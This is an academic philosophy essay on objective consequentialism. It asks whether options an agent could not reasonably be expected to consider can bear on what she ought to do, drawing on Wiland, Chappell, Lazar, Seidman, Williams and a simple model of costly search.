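An objective consequentialist can accept all this. On this view, "wrong" means only that something else would have been better, so calling the clerk's action wrong doesn't blame the clerk. The title of Moore's *Objective consequentialism, right actions, and good people* (2007) mentions both right actions and good people, which are easy to confuse here. Whether an action is right is a separate question from whether the person who did it is good, so a consequentialist can say that very good people seldom do what is best, just as very good archers seldom hit the exact centre of the target.

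This makes the conclusion less shocking, but it depends on treating "wrong" as another word for "not best". Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, describes a doctor who gives a patient a drug that, on all her evidence, will almost certainly cure him and cannot harm him, but it kills him. Spelman observes that we might admit she failed to do what was best, but we would not say she violated a moral obligation. Spelman adds that people who violate moral obligations deserve punishment, and the doctor plainly does not. Most consequentialists will reject that link with punishment, but they still have to choose what they mean by "wrong". Wiland's conclusion that nearly every act is wrong is odd to say but probably true if it means only that something better was possible, and very hard to believe if it means that people violate their obligations almost constantly. The considerability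 condition is about obligations, so a consequentialist who opposes it has to defend the second claim.

A word that applies to nearly everything also stops being useful, since it no longer distinguishes phoning patients from stealing their pensions. Saying that rightness comes in degrees doesn't solve this if the best available act sets the top of the scale, because ordinary acts then score almost the same. Suppose playing cards is worth 0, phoning 10 and typing the cure 1,000,000. Phoning is then 0.001 per cent right and playing cards is 0 per cent right, which makes a serious difference between two ordinary ways of spending half an hour look negligible.

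Comparing acts with one another works better, because phoning beats cards by 10 whatever else is possible. In *Good and bad actions*, Norcross (1997) argues that consequentialists can judge actions only as better or worse than possible alternatives, and that this makes consequentialism stronger. The version known as scalar consequentialism has no account of rightness, so Wiland's argument doesn't apply to it and the considerability condition has nothing to limit. Norcross also offers a contextualist account of "right", on which the word's application varies with the context, and a context might well pick out the alternatives that people could be expected to think of. But *Is Norcross Right about Right?* objects that this is itself an account of rightness, which scalar consequentialism is supposed to do without.

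Another response is to leave the criterion alone and recommend a good decision procedure. Wiland (2008) discusses a similar response in *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories*, arguing that indirect consequentialists treat decision procedures just as direct consequentialists treat actions, so the same problems return. For example, of all the procedures the clerk could follow, the one with the best consequences may be a list of 3,000 keys to press in order.

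Crocker gives up the objective criterion and holds that people should consider as many promising alternatives as is reasonable, given the importance of the decision and the time available, and then choose the one with the best reasonably foreseeable consequences. Elinor Mason defends a related view, on which the right act is the one that would make sense given reasonable beliefs, probability estimates and understanding of value. Forschler (2009), in *Truth and Acceptance Conditions for Moral Statements Can Be Identical*, also concludes that consequentialists should abandon the objective versions of their theory. On views like these, the clerk can act rightly by phoning the patients. The considerability condition is meant to give the same result while still ranking her options by what would actually happen.

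### How the three readings treat the clerk

Suppose that C, the set of options the clerk can reasonably be expected to consider, includes phoning and playing cards but not typing any text that describes the cure.

The filter reading requires nothing of the clerk, just as it required nothing of the passer-by, so she may play cards. The problem in the street arose from one obscure manoeuvre, but if Wiland is right, something outside C is best at almost every moment of almost everyone's life. The filter reading then requires almost nothing of anybody, so it avoids the conclusion that nearly every act is wrong only by permitting nearly every act, including murder. That seems to me a sufficient reason to drop it.

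The menu reading requires her to phone the patients if nothing else in C is better. It also implies that she would act wrongly if she idly hit the keys and produced the cure. The floor reading forbids cards but permits phoning and any text that would do at least as much good.

Both the menu and the floor readings therefore let ordinary people act rightly, but perhaps not very often. The options in C are still ranked by their actual consequences, including the remote ones. Suppose that C has five members and the clerk cannot tell which will turn out best over the next thousand years. Her chance of picking the best is about one in five. That is far better than one in 10^4097, but she would still do wrong about four times out of five, and she may not feel that the condition has solved her problem. A defender could improve these odds only by ignoring remote consequences or assuming that they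 mostly cancel out, and the condition provides no reason to do either.

### Why she should not sit down and type

The claim that the clerk ought to type the cure faces a further difficulty. Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, defend a principle called upward monotonicity. If doing X entails doing Y, and you objectively ought to do X, then you objectively ought to do Y. For example, if you ought to call your aunt, you ought to call someone. Typing the cure entails typing, so if the clerk ought to type the cure, she ought to sit down and type. But if she did, she would fill a page with something useless and the patients would not get their calls.

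Muñoz and Spencer raise the problem with a version of the miners case. The rescuer knows that she objectively ought to block shaft A or objectively ought to block shaft B. Given monotonicity, she can work out that she objectively ought to block a shaft. But she would be reckless to do it, and an equally ignorant adviser would be wrong to tell her "Block a shaft!" So she can know that she objectively *ought* to do something and still be right not to do it.

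One could reject monotonicity instead. Muñoz and Spencer discuss Jackson and Pargetter's well-known counterexample, in which Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepted, he would never write it, which would be worse than declining. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to accept and write, but that it is not true that he ought to accept. Someone who agrees with them can say that whether the clerk ought to type depends on what she would type.

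Muñoz and Spencer reply partly with evidence about language. "You don't have to wear a tie or scarf" implies that you don't have to wear a tie, as we would expect if having to do something specific implied having to do the more general thing. They also think this principle holds in the miners case even if it fails elsewhere, because someone who knew all the facts would block the right shaft, and in doing so would block a shaft.

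Muñoz and Spencer's own solution is to accept that objective oughts have less authority than philosophers suppose. They allow that if someone knows she objectively ought to take a fully specific option, she subjectively ought to take it. So if the clerk somehow knew that she ought to press exactly these 3,000 keys, she should press them. But people rarely know such things, and sometimes they can follow a more general ought well enough. Suppose an avalanche has trapped 100 climbers in one of two caves, and the leader of a rescue team does not know which. Ten more climbers will die on the way down unless the team brings snowmobiles. She ought to send the snowmobiles, because they will save those ten whichever cave the team tries first. Sitting down to type is different, because its value depends entirely on which keys the clerk then presses. They conclude that knowledge of objective *value*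 guides people in such cases.

The menu and floor readings avoid the original problem because neither requires the clerk to type the cure. The floor reading still has a milder version of it. On that reading, she may type the cure, and if permission also carries over from specific acts to general ones, she may sit down and type. The natural reply is that this means only that some way of typing is permissible, not that whatever she would in fact type is permissible.

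### Limiting the options by control

Under the considerability condition, the clerk keeps all her options, but some of them cannot be required of her. A rival remedy is to deny that typing the cure was ever one of her options. Its obvious advantage is that "ought implies can" already gives a reason to exclude what an agent cannot control, whereas a defender of considerability still has to find a reason for treating one kind of ignorance differently from another.

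Brian Hedden's theory is the clearest example. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, describes it as the view that an agent's options at a time are the decisions she can make then. More exactly, they form a maximal set of mutually exclusive propositions of the form "she decides to do such-and-such", each of which she can bring about. Hedden proposed this for the subjective ought, so that agents could always know their options, but we can see what follows if we apply it to the objective ought.

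The clerk can hardly decide to type the cure under that description, because she is sure she would fail. Nor can she decide to type it under a description that lists the keys, because the list would be 3,000 characters long, more than she can hold in mind. She could decide on one key at a time, and the right 3,000 decisions in a row would produce the text. But all she can decide now is to press a single key, such as T, or to type a short phrase. If she pressed T, she would probably go on to type something other than the cure.

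*What Are Our Options?* instead defines an agent's options as the actions that are "scrupulously securable" by her at the time. Roughly, an act is securable now if she could now have some intention or similar attitude that would lead her to do it. "Scrupulously" restricts which attitudes count, but this makes no difference here. The clerk cannot secure the text either, because no intention she could have would lead her to type all of it. Both theories therefore seem to exclude typing the page about the cure from her options without mentioning what it is reasonable to expect.

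Koon thinks that Hedden is wrong to restrict options to decisions. Hedden wants an agent's options to depend only on her mental state, so that two people in the same mental state have the same options. But any agent could have a mental duplicate who is an instant away from being hit by an unseen bus. The duplicate has no time to do or decide anything, so she has no options. On Hedden's view, the original agent would then have no options either, and neither would anyone else. Koon concludes that options depend partly on the outside world, and that this leaves little reason to restrict them to decisions.

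On Koon's own proposal, an option specifies what the agent does with every muscle and mental faculty over a short interval, in as much detail as she can control. If she is resolute enough and conditions are stable, an option can usually extend further into the future. Pressing any particular key is clearly an option on this view, and so is typing the cure if we may string ten minutes of keystrokes together. Koon admits that the proposal leads to a "dizzying proliferation of options", but points out that Hedden's does too, since each way of positioning the body corresponds to a different decision. Koon also requires options to exclude one another, so typing and typing the cure cannot both be options. This prevents a theory from ranking typing separately, but it does not show that "she ought to type" is false.

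*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) also finds it unsatisfactory to identify options with acts of deciding, intending or trying. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz asks why agents should know what they can will any better than they know what else they can do, but ends up treating the picture of special acts of willing as almost correct. The same paper discusses Jackson's doctor with the three pills. "Curing the patient" is a bad description of her option when we evaluate the choice from her perspective, because she can't tell which choice would cure the patient. "Typing the cure" is a bad description of the clerk's option for the same reason. But this rule is about evaluating choices from the agent's perspective, so the keystrokes can still be an option when we consider all the facts.

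Typing the curing text may still be an option on the account of *objective* options in *Objects of Choice*. On this account, an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if some possible variation in her beliefs and desires would lead to it. Schwarz leaves open what counts as a possible variation, and asks whether someone with severe arachnophobia could possibly want to touch a spider. If the clerk had memorised the text and firmly believed that it described a cure, she would decide to type it. If that is a possible variation of her actual state of mind, typing the text is one of her options and control does not exclude it. But it is not an option if the variation has to preserve what she now remembers.

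Crocker raises a similar question about the national anthem of Liechtenstein. Crocker does not know the tune and is not a good pianist, but the piano has all its keys, and some possible state of Crocker's brain would have produced the anthem. Could Crocker have played the first three notes but not the first three bars? Crocker thinks that any line between what he could and could not have played is arbitrary. That may be too pessimistic, since human memory has limits and a theory of control can refer to them. But it would still follow that typing the cure is outside a person's control only because the text is long.

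### A shorter cure

Suppose the text of the cure is much shorter. Taking aspirin at breakfast happens to cure the disease, for reasons nobody has guessed, and the doctors would try it if someone suggested it. The clerk only has to send "give aspirin with breakfast", which is one of about 7 × 10^45 possible texts of 27 characters, including spaces. She can easily keep this message in mind, decide to type it, and do so. She has at least as much control over sending it as over making the phone calls, yet nobody could reasonably expect her to consider it.

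A theory that limits options only by control therefore still implies that she acts wrongly when she phones the patients. The theory has the same problem with winning lottery numbers, since anyone can decide to enter six numbers. Wiland's conclusion requires only a few short, easy acts with extraordinary consequences, and a control requirement does not rule those out.

A defender of control could reply that she cannot decide to send a message that has never crossed her mind. But, as with the self-absorbed passer-by, that would also excuse a clerk too absorbed in her card game to think of phoning the patients. To count the phone calls as obligatory but not the message about aspirin, the defender also has to appeal to considerability.

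## A man who can move one finger: sets of options too large to survey

The clerk at her keyboard has too many possible messages to go through, even when the one that matters is short. Chappell (2001), in *Option Ranges*, argues that nobody's options are few enough to survey, even those of someone who can make very few movements. A paralysed man who can move only one finger, and only slightly, has more options than moving it or not. He could, for example, spend a month tapping out a Morse translation of the *Iliad* for someone to write down. Acts are not the same as physical movements, and he could do indefinitely many things by moving his finger.

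### Why nobody may know which option is best

Chappell's target is objective consequentialism, under the name of act consequentialism. The argument has five steps:

1. Every set of options is indefinitely large.
2. So no finite mind can know the results of a complete survey of someone's options.
3. So no finite mind can ever know that an act has the best consequences of all those available.
4. So no finite mind can ever apply act consequentialism's criterion of rightness.
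5. So act consequentialism is an empty theory.

The first step rests on the claim that possibilities are dense, meaning that between any two similar ways of acting there is a third that resembles each of them more closely than they resemble each other. The man who can move only one finger shows that a person with two movements can still have more than two options. A consequentialist who replies that some imaginable person has just two options therefore has to do more than imagine a person with two movements.

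Denseness concerns what could happen, though, and an option has to be something the agent can do. Nobody controls a finger with unlimited precision. Suppose the man can decide ten times a second whether his finger is up or down. In one minute he could produce 2^600 patterns, or about 4 × 10^180. This number is finite, so the first step is doubtful. But it is too large for anyone to get through, which is all the second step requires.

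The third step does not follow from the second, because people sometimes know which member of a huge set ranks highest without inspecting them all, as with the largest whole number below a trillion. The philosopher John Skorupski put a practical case to Chappell, in which a bomb in this building is about to explode and any moderately intelligent person sees at once that the best option is to leave. Chappell replies that people in the building know that leaving is the *right* thing to do given their information, but not that it is the best, since the exits might be booby-trapped or there might be a larger bomb outside.

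This is a good reason to doubt that they know what is best, but it has nothing to do with the number of options. Someone who could only leave or stay would be just as ignorant of the bomb outside. A better example for Chappell's purpose would be an act nobody has thought of that would also save the building, such as pulling out a particular wire. Such an act probably exists in most emergencies, so the third step may be close to the truth even though the argument for it is incomplete.

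The fourth step is false as it stands. On this theory, knowing that an act is right requires knowing that no alternative is better, but knowing that it is wrong requires finding only one better alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who tortures and kills his children. This might conceivably maximise utility, but observers have adequate reason to believe that it doesn't, even without surveying his options. So finite minds can use the theory to identify wrong acts, though not right ones, but if Wiland is right, nearly everything anyone does is wrong by this criterion.

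### Whether a criterion has to be usable

If nobody could apply the criterion, the theory would be empty only if a criterion had to be usable. Chappell leaves it to followers of Wittgenstein to say whether a criterion that nobody can use is useless or not a criterion at all. Consequentialists usually reply with analogies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, although golfers don't calculate forces before they swing. Likewise, the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best procedure may be to buy an index fund.

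In both analogies, people can check the results, since physicists measure where balls land and investors find out what they earned. Chappell similarly contrasts act consequentialism with statistics, whose unproved assumptions are tolerable because people can check whether its predictions are true. Act consequentialism yields only verdicts about which acts are right, and those verdicts are what is in dispute.

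Still, a claim can be true even if nobody can check it. One grain of sand on a beach is the heaviest, though no one will ever find out which. The criterion may likewise pick out an act that no one can identify, so the argument does not show that the criterion is false. The argument does undermine some of the ways consequentialists use the criterion. If they recommend first-aid rules on the ground that following them has the best consequences of any procedure, they are claiming to have compared indefinitely many procedures. They can know at most that these rules work better than the others people have tried.

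Chappell also denies that the best can serve as an ideal to aim at, because we don't know what getting closer to it would be. That seems too strong. In Crocker's example, a basketball coach can sensibly tell the players to score as many points as possible, though nobody can say what the maximum is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar approach to belief, on which a reflective adult comes closer than a child to an ideal neither can reach, by checking more beliefs for consistency. But people cannot approach the best *act* by doing something similar to it. As Crocker notes, a lottery entry that is wrong only in its last number does not win the jackpot.

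This gives the considerability condition only limited support. C, the set of options an agent can be expected to consider, may be small enough to go through, but those options still rank by their actual consequences, which the people in the building can't be sure of. So if a criterion has to be usable, the menu and floor readings fail as well.

### Who draws up the list

People often reason from a short list of options. If someone can do A, B or C, and C scores highest, they conclude that she should do C. Chappell asks why she should do anything on the list if it leaves out most of her options, and suggests that every option on it might have to be "serious", meaning that it deserves consideration by a practically wise agent. The suggestion follows Bernard Williams's thought that a man who says of his business rivals "we could have them killed" has already gone wrong, even if he mentions the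 idea only to dismiss it.

The suggestion must also require that the list contain all the serious options, because a list made up only of serious options may still leave some out. A doctor who compares two sensible treatments has no reason to conclude that the better one is required if a third sensible treatment is better still. With this requirement added, the suggestion closely resembles the menu reading.

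On the floor reading, leaving an option out of C does not forbid it. If murder is not a serious option, it falls outside C and cannot raise the floor, but it is still permissible whenever its consequences are good enough. A defender of the floor reading who wants to forbid murder needs a separate prohibition or a ranking that puts murder very low.

Chappell's last accusation is that choosing which options to list can settle the verdict in advance. Dudley, a shipwrecked sailor adrift with two other men and a cabin boy, argued that it was better to kill one of them than for all to die. The others answered that they would see a ship tomorrow. If the only options are killing one person and letting everyone die, killing has the better consequences. The comparison changes once the list includes waiting for rescue, or waiting until the boy, who seemed to be dying, was dead. In the novel *Sophie's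 Choice*, a Nazi doctor orders a mother to choose which of her two children will die, and threatens to send both to their deaths if she refuses. He leaves out other things she could do, such as asking him to take her instead or spitting in his face. Chappell thinks act consequentialists are generally just as selective when they invite people to deliberate about eating cabin boys or killing the infant Hitler.

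The accusation may be fair to some thought experiments, but it does not apply to objective consequentialism, which ranks every available act. A consequentialist can answer Dudley by naming a better act that he left out. The considerability condition is more vulnerable to the accusation because it deliberately excludes some available acts. Lars Bergström, whom Chappell cites, admitted that it is hard to fix a set of alternatives without making normative judgments. A defender of the condition can admit this too, but has to prevent Dudley from ruling out waiting by deciding that it was not worth considering. One way is to determine how much effort people owe one another in searching for options, regardless of what the search would find.

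### Settling for less than the best

Some consequentialists ask people only to "satisfice", or do something close enough to the best. Chappell replies that nobody can tell how close an act is to the best without knowing what the best is, but in a note exempts theories that fix a minimum in some other way. Seth Lazar objects in *Accommodating Options* that these theories do not explain why the threshold is in one place and not another. They can also excuse too much. Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, discusses Michael Slote's example of a home-seller who asks a satisfactory price when she could get more without added delay or risk. It is hard to see why she should turn down money that she could at least give away.

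The floor reading deals with both problems by setting the threshold at the value of the best act the agent could be expected to consider. Anyone selling a house can be expected to consider asking a higher price.

Another proposal is to rank acts by their *expected* consequences. Chappell asks whose expectations count. If they are the agent's, she can't consider all her possible acts even in a calm hour, and her expectations may be mistaken, in which case they can't determine what is right. If she is never mistaken, she resembles no actual person, and the theory again ranks acts by their actual consequences. But many consequentialists hold an intermediate view, that what matters is what the agent could reasonably foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and the teenager dies. Those who think Alice acted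 rightly will reject the claim that a mistaken expectation can't make an act right. Chappell's point about considering all the possible acts is harder to answer, since a theory of how to estimate consequences does not specify which acts Alice should make estimates for.

A third proposal is to look for the best option one can find in the time available. Chappell objects that this only adds a second problem, finding the best time limit. The same objection applies to Herbert Simon, a founder of the study of bounded rationality. Simon thought that for some problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, a theory of rationality should describe efficient procedures for reaching good solutions, not the best solutions themselves. He called behaviour *procedurally rational* when it results from appropriate deliberation. Chappell answers that a very good option would be worth a very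 long search, and people have no general way of telling whether one exists.

### Deciding how long to decide

A regress underlies this complaint. Thorstad illustrates it with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could pick a sum at once, or first choose a method for working out a sum. But there are many methods, so she could first choose a way of choosing among them, and so on. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) quotes an older puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage. The usual theory of rational choice implies that a person betting on a remote digit of π should calculate the digit, even if calculating it costs more than the prize is worth. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox.

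Lipman's solution is to let the regress continue. He starts with the acts open to the agent, adds every way of investigating them, then adds every way of investigating those, and so on, past all the finite stages if necessary. He proves that this eventually produces a set of options to which the next stage adds nothing. The agent then takes whichever option in the set she perceives as best. She does not have to go through the stages herself, since the person building the model does that. Thorstad doubts that the resulting problem has much to do with any problem that limited people face. Lipman's solution is also of little use for overlooked options, because his agent starts with some impression, however poor, of how good each of her acts is.

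Thorstad prefers to assess the search and the resulting choice separately. A traveller may look for a hotel by taking the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. This can be a rational way to search even if she misses a far better room six miles away, but Thorstad thinks that booking the worse room is still irrational. An objective consequentialist can similarly say that the passer-by in the street searched faultlessly but failed to do what she ought. The defender of the considerability condition thinks that a faultless search limits what she ought to do.

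Neither of them requires the passer-by to decide how long to search, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on. People can search well out of habit, and others can judge whether someone searched enough without assuming that she ever decided how long to search.

### A search with a price

A simple model shows what "enough" might mean. Suppose the values of an agent's options are spread evenly between 0 and 1. She examines them one at a time in random order, learns the value of each as she examines it, and pays 0.001 each time. If she examines n of them, the best has an expected value of n/(n + 1), so after costs she can expect

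n/(n + 1) − 0.001n.

The nth examination raises the expected value of the best option found by 1/(n(n + 1)), and it is worth making if this is more than 0.001. The 31st adds 1/992, which is slightly more than 0.001, but the 32nd adds only 1/1056. If she has to fix the number in advance, she should therefore examine 31 options. The best of them has an expected value of about 0.969, or 0.938 after subtracting 0.001 for each examination.

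More generally, if the values run from 0 to s and each examination subtracts c from the value obtained, the right number of examinations is the largest n for which n(n + 1) is at most s/c. This is roughly the square root of s/c.

| Range of values | Cost of each examination | Number to examine | Expected best | After costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.467 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 9 | 0.900 | 0.810 |
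| 0 to 1 | 0.001 | 31 | 0.969 | 0.938 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.001 | 315 | 99.68 | 99.37 |

Raising the stakes a hundredfold makes it worth examining about ten times as many options. But if the loss from examining each option also rises a hundredfold, the number goes back to 31. This matters in emergencies, where delay does more harm when more is at stake, so the passer-by may have good reason to consider no more options than someone choosing a bottle of vinegar.

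We can define a reasonable search as one that continues until examining another option would, on average, lose more than it would gain, given what the searcher could be expected to know about the stakes, the losses from searching and the spread of values. An option is in C if a reasonable search would reach it. Outside the model, it is often clear enough which options qualify, because options don't occur to people in random order. People think of phoning for help almost at once but never think of an obscure series of presses and turns.

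In the model, if there are 1,000 options, a search of 31 has about a 3 per cent chance of including the best one, so the agent's obligations would depend on whether she was lucky enough to find it. A defender of the considerability condition could instead require her to choose an option worth at least 0.969, the value of the best option that a reasonable search finds on average. But the best of 31 options falls below 0.969 about 37 per cent of the time, so more than a third of faultless searchers would act wrongly. The remaining possibility is to require only that she search reasonably and take the best option she finds. That comes close to Crocker's proposal, but it is a rule about how to deliberate, and the considerability condition was meant to be part of a criterion of rightness.

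The agent can do better if she doesn't decide in advance how many options to examine. Her best policy is to stop at the first option worth at least 1 − √0.002, or about 0.955. She will examine about 22 options on average and can expect about 0.955 after costs, instead of 0.938. This is the hotel-seeker's method, with the standard calculated from the cost of searching. So taking the first option that is good enough can be the best way to search, even if "good enough" is a poor account of what makes an act right.

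All this assumes that she knows how much effort each examination takes and how widely the options' values are spread, and finding these out takes effort too. But in the model, she gains little by being precise about how many options to examine. Examining 20 gives her a net value of 0.932, and examining 45 gives her 0.933. If she would otherwise have stopped at 20, working out the best number gains her only about 0.005, so the calculation isn't worth doing if it takes as much effort as six examinations. Thorstad observes that the effort needed to solve these higher-level problems climbs quickly while the benefits soon diminish.

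That is a reason to stop searching early when values are spread evenly, but it does not answer Chappell's complaint in general. If nearly every option is worth nothing and one might be worth a million, how long to search depends almost entirely on the chance of finding that one. The clerk has no idea how likely it is that some short message would cure a disease.

### Search as a cost to the agent

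If cost explains why people may stop searching, perhaps a principle about cost could replace the considerability condition. Lazar proposes that an act is permissible if no morally better act has reasonable marginal costs to the agent. A second clause lets people forgo benefits to themselves. Suppose a burning building has three doors. Using the first saves one person at no cost to the rescuer. Using the second saves four but leaves the rescuer moderately bruised, and using the third saves ten but causes third-degree burns over the rescuer's whole body. Lazar judges that the rescuer must use the second or third door.

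The effort of finding an option can be counted as one of the burdens of taking it. To discover the manoeuvre, the passer-by might need years of medical research, which is too much to ask, so she is permitted to give compressions. Thinking of the phone would take her a second, so self-absorption is no excuse for failing to think of it. And since greater benefits justify greater burdens, people have to search harder when more is at stake. The considerability condition was meant to give these same verdicts.

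But they depend on the burden of *discovering* the manoeuvre, not the burden of performing it. If the passer-by happened to make the right presses and turns, doing so would be almost no burden to her. Lazar's principle compares acts, and this one is morally better than compressions and only trivially burdensome, so she is not permitted to give compressions after all. Lazar allows an act to be a whole plan, such as finding a better treatment and then using it. That plan is too burdensome, and the man would die in the meantime, but the bare movements are still available to her.

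One could stipulate that the cost of an act includes everything the agent would have to spend to do it deliberately, knowing what it would achieve. But this cost is much like Scheall and Crutchfield's epistemic burden, and it excuses the rescuers at the mine as well as the passer-by. The stipulation therefore answers the parity objection but gives up the claim that the rescuers objectively ought to block shaft A. A defender who wants to keep that claim has to explain why the cost of an act includes finding the option but not finding out its effects.

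### When no option is best

The cases so far have all had a best option, even if nobody could find it, but an infinite set of options may not have one. Gustafsson (2019), in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, mentions in a note that each act might then have a worse outcome than some other act, and that every act would then, arguably plausibly, be wrong. Gustafsson therefore applies the principle that people can always comply with morality only to finite sets of acts. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) treats conflicts between maximising rules and other plausible principles as a common theme in infinite cases.

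Muñoz, in *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation*, describes a dial that an agent can set to any real number from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 or 1 causes a disaster, and between them, higher settings give better results. No setting is best, because for any setting between 0 and 1, a slightly higher one would be better. If the agent's only obligation is to choose the best setting, then she has no obligation even to avoid 0 and 1. But a set of infinitely many options can still include a best one. If 1 were safe and better than every lower setting, it would be the best. Chappell's claim about denseness therefore doesn't imply that the man with one finger has no best option.

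The filter reading again requires nothing. For the person at the dial, the implications of the other two readings depend on C. If she can be expected to consider only settings with two decimal places, the menu reading requires 0.99 and forbids 0.995, even though 0.995 is better. The floor reading sensibly permits anything from 0.99 up to, but not including, 1. If she can instead be expected to keep adding nines (0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on), C has no best member either, so the menu reading requires nothing and the floor reading forbids every setting.

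The burden of searching can stop this. Suppose the value of a setting equals its number, and considering each further nine subtracts 0.001. The third nine is worth considering, since it adds 0.009, but the fourth is not, since it adds only 0.0009. The floor is then 0.999. This works because the gains shrink. Muñoz also mentions Christoph Fehige's example, in which John can name any whole number and relieve that many people of starvation. Each zero John adds multiplies the number of people by ten, so if every zero is equally burdensome to consider, the next one is always worth considering. Only the time he has left to speak would limit C.

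## A couple who will not think about moving: good reasons not to consider the best option

Besides the effort of searching, Seidman describes other good reasons not to consider an option. Some of them apply even to options that the agent already knows about and could look into in an afternoon.

### Cleveland and Walmart

Suppose some people plan a holiday without considering Cleveland, although they would enjoy a week there more than a week anywhere else. They still have good reason not to consider it, because researching a city properly takes an evening and hundreds of other cities seem just as promising.

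In other cases, the time and effort of considering an option explain much less of why someone has good reason not to consider it. Imagine a couple who keep a shop in a small town, where a new Walmart threatens to put them out of business. They could sell up and leave, but for now they refuse to consider it. One reason is that if they discuss leaving every evening, they may warm to the idea just because they have got used to it. People tend to grow fonder of things they encounter repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect.

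Thinking about leaving would also distract them from less obvious solutions. While comparing house prices in other towns, they would not be working out whether they could repair appliances, which Walmart sells but does not service, or share premises with the pharmacy.

Seidman is most interested in reasons that come from goods that nothing can replace in kind. If someone steals the couple's van, the insurer can pay for another that does the same job. If the couple leave town, they may make new friends and be happier overall, but they will not get back these friends or this shop. Seidman argues that people who value such goods should be conservative. They can reasonably start with "no-regrets" options, which would sacrifice none of these goods, and consider others only when the consequences of holding back have become intolerable.

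The couple's reasons for refusing to think about leaving can weaken even if they love the town as much as ever. Suppose the shop loses $2,000 a month, they have savings of $60,000, and moving would cost $24,000. In the first month they have plenty of money and untried ideas. By the end of the twelfth they have lost $24,000 and the repair business has failed, so thinking about leaving no longer distracts them from anything better. Six months after that, they will have only just enough left to move, and if they stay longer they won't be able to afford it.

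Conservatism can still turn out badly. Suppose a buyer would have paid a very good price for the shop in the third month, but had bought another shop by the time the couple began to think about selling. The couple may have been reasonable throughout and still have missed their best option.

### Most reason without an obligation

In the third month, the couple had most reason to sell the shop but also good reason not to think about selling it. Seidman argues that both can be true at once. The reasons don't compete, because the reasons to sell depend on what selling would achieve, while the reasons not to think about it depend on how thinking about it would affect the couple.

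An agent can be obliged to do something even if she has good reason not to consider it, which undermines a tempting argument for the considerability condition. Suppose a woman has promised to feed her neighbour's cat within the hour, and someone offers her $5,000 to spend that hour without thinking about the cat. She may have good reason to take the money, but she still owes it to her neighbour to feed the cat.

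A defender can reply that the condition concerns what other people can reasonably expect of the agent. The neighbour can expect her to keep the cat in mind, even if someone pays her to forget it. It is much less clear that anyone could demand that the shopkeepers start thinking, in the third month, about leaving. Seidman's reasons therefore help the defender only when they make it unreasonable to demand that the agent consider the option.

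But the couple still had most reason to sell. If their savings were meant for their daughter's education, the choice affected more than their own interests. The defender then has to say that they were not obliged to do what they had most moral reason to do.

Williams gives independent grounds for saying so in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. People admire some acts that they would not blame anyone for omitting, so the act best supported by moral reasons need not be an obligation. Williams thinks obligations exist to make people reliable, because everyone needs to be able to count on not being killed and on others keeping their promises. Obligations give certain considerations priority when people decide what to do, so that others can reasonably expect them to behave in some ways and not in others. But people cannot rely on someone to do what nobody could expect her to think of.

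This seems a better foundation for the condition than guidance or fairness, but it doesn't quite fit. For Williams, an obligation is one ethical consideration among others, and someone may reasonably break a promise for an important cause without being obliged to support it. But the considerability condition is about what a person must do once everything has been taken into account. The appeal to reliability also excuses too many people. Nobody could count on the rescuers at the mine to block shaft A, since nobody could expect them to know where the miners were, yet under the condition they are still obliged to block it.

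An objective consequentialist may object that separating obligations from reasons changes the subject, because the couple wanted to know what they had most reason to do. The couple did want to know that, but their daughter may want to know whether they *owed* it to her to sell. They may not have, even if selling would have been best.

### Killing a business rival

Williams describes a man who mentions killing his rivals, if only to dismiss the idea. He too considers something he should have left out, but the time and effort of thinking about it have little to do with what is wrong with him. Williams says that some concerns are best embodied in "deliberative silence", meaning that certain acts never come to mind. Chappell answers that a consideration absent from deliberation can still belong in a justification. A good person never thinks of murdering a competitor, but a full account of why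 her conduct was right can still mention that murder would have been wrong.

The considerability condition gives unconsidered options a special status in the criterion of rightness itself, so it has to distinguish between the manoeuvre that would have saved the collapsed man and the businessman's option of murdering his rival. The passer-by can't reasonably be expected to consider the manoeuvre because it is too remote, but everyone would be delighted if she did think of it. Murder is morally unthinkable, and people expect the businessman not to consider it.

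Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, discuss a distinction of Elizabeth Anscombe's that suggests a test for telling remote options from unthinkable ones. Anscombe separated ordinary reasons, which count for or against the available options, from what she called *logoi*, such as rules, rights and promises, which limit the options a person may consider. A chess player who has already moved her king may not castle, and telling her that castling would save her queen is beside the point. But telling the passer-by what the manoeuvre would achieve is the way to get her to consider it. Learning about the benefits can make a remote option worth considering, but an unthinkable option normally stays excluded even then.

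Suppose a manufacturer discovers that a rival is selling dangerous heaters. He can do nothing, which is worth 0, or report the rival to the regulator, which is worth 60. An obscure modification that nobody has thought of would make the heaters safe and is worth 80. Killing the rival would stop the sales at once and, counting only its consequences, is worth 90. The manufacturer can be expected to consider only the first two options, so the floor is 60. As discussed in the last section, the floor reading permits the murder unless the defender adds a prohibition.

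The problem gets worse if he thinks of killing the rival. The manoeuvre enters C, the set of options that fix the floor, once the passer-by thinks of it and sees some point in it. If murder entered C in the same way, it would be the best option both in C and overall. The filter, menu and floor readings would then all require it, and he would have a duty to kill because he had a wicked idea.

The defender therefore has to remove the set of unthinkable options, U, before ranking the rest. On the revised floor reading, an act is permissible if and only if it is not in U and no option in C but not in U has better consequences.

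| Option | Value | Floor reading | Floor reading if murder enters C | Revised floor reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Report the rival | 60 | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Make the modification | 80 | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible |
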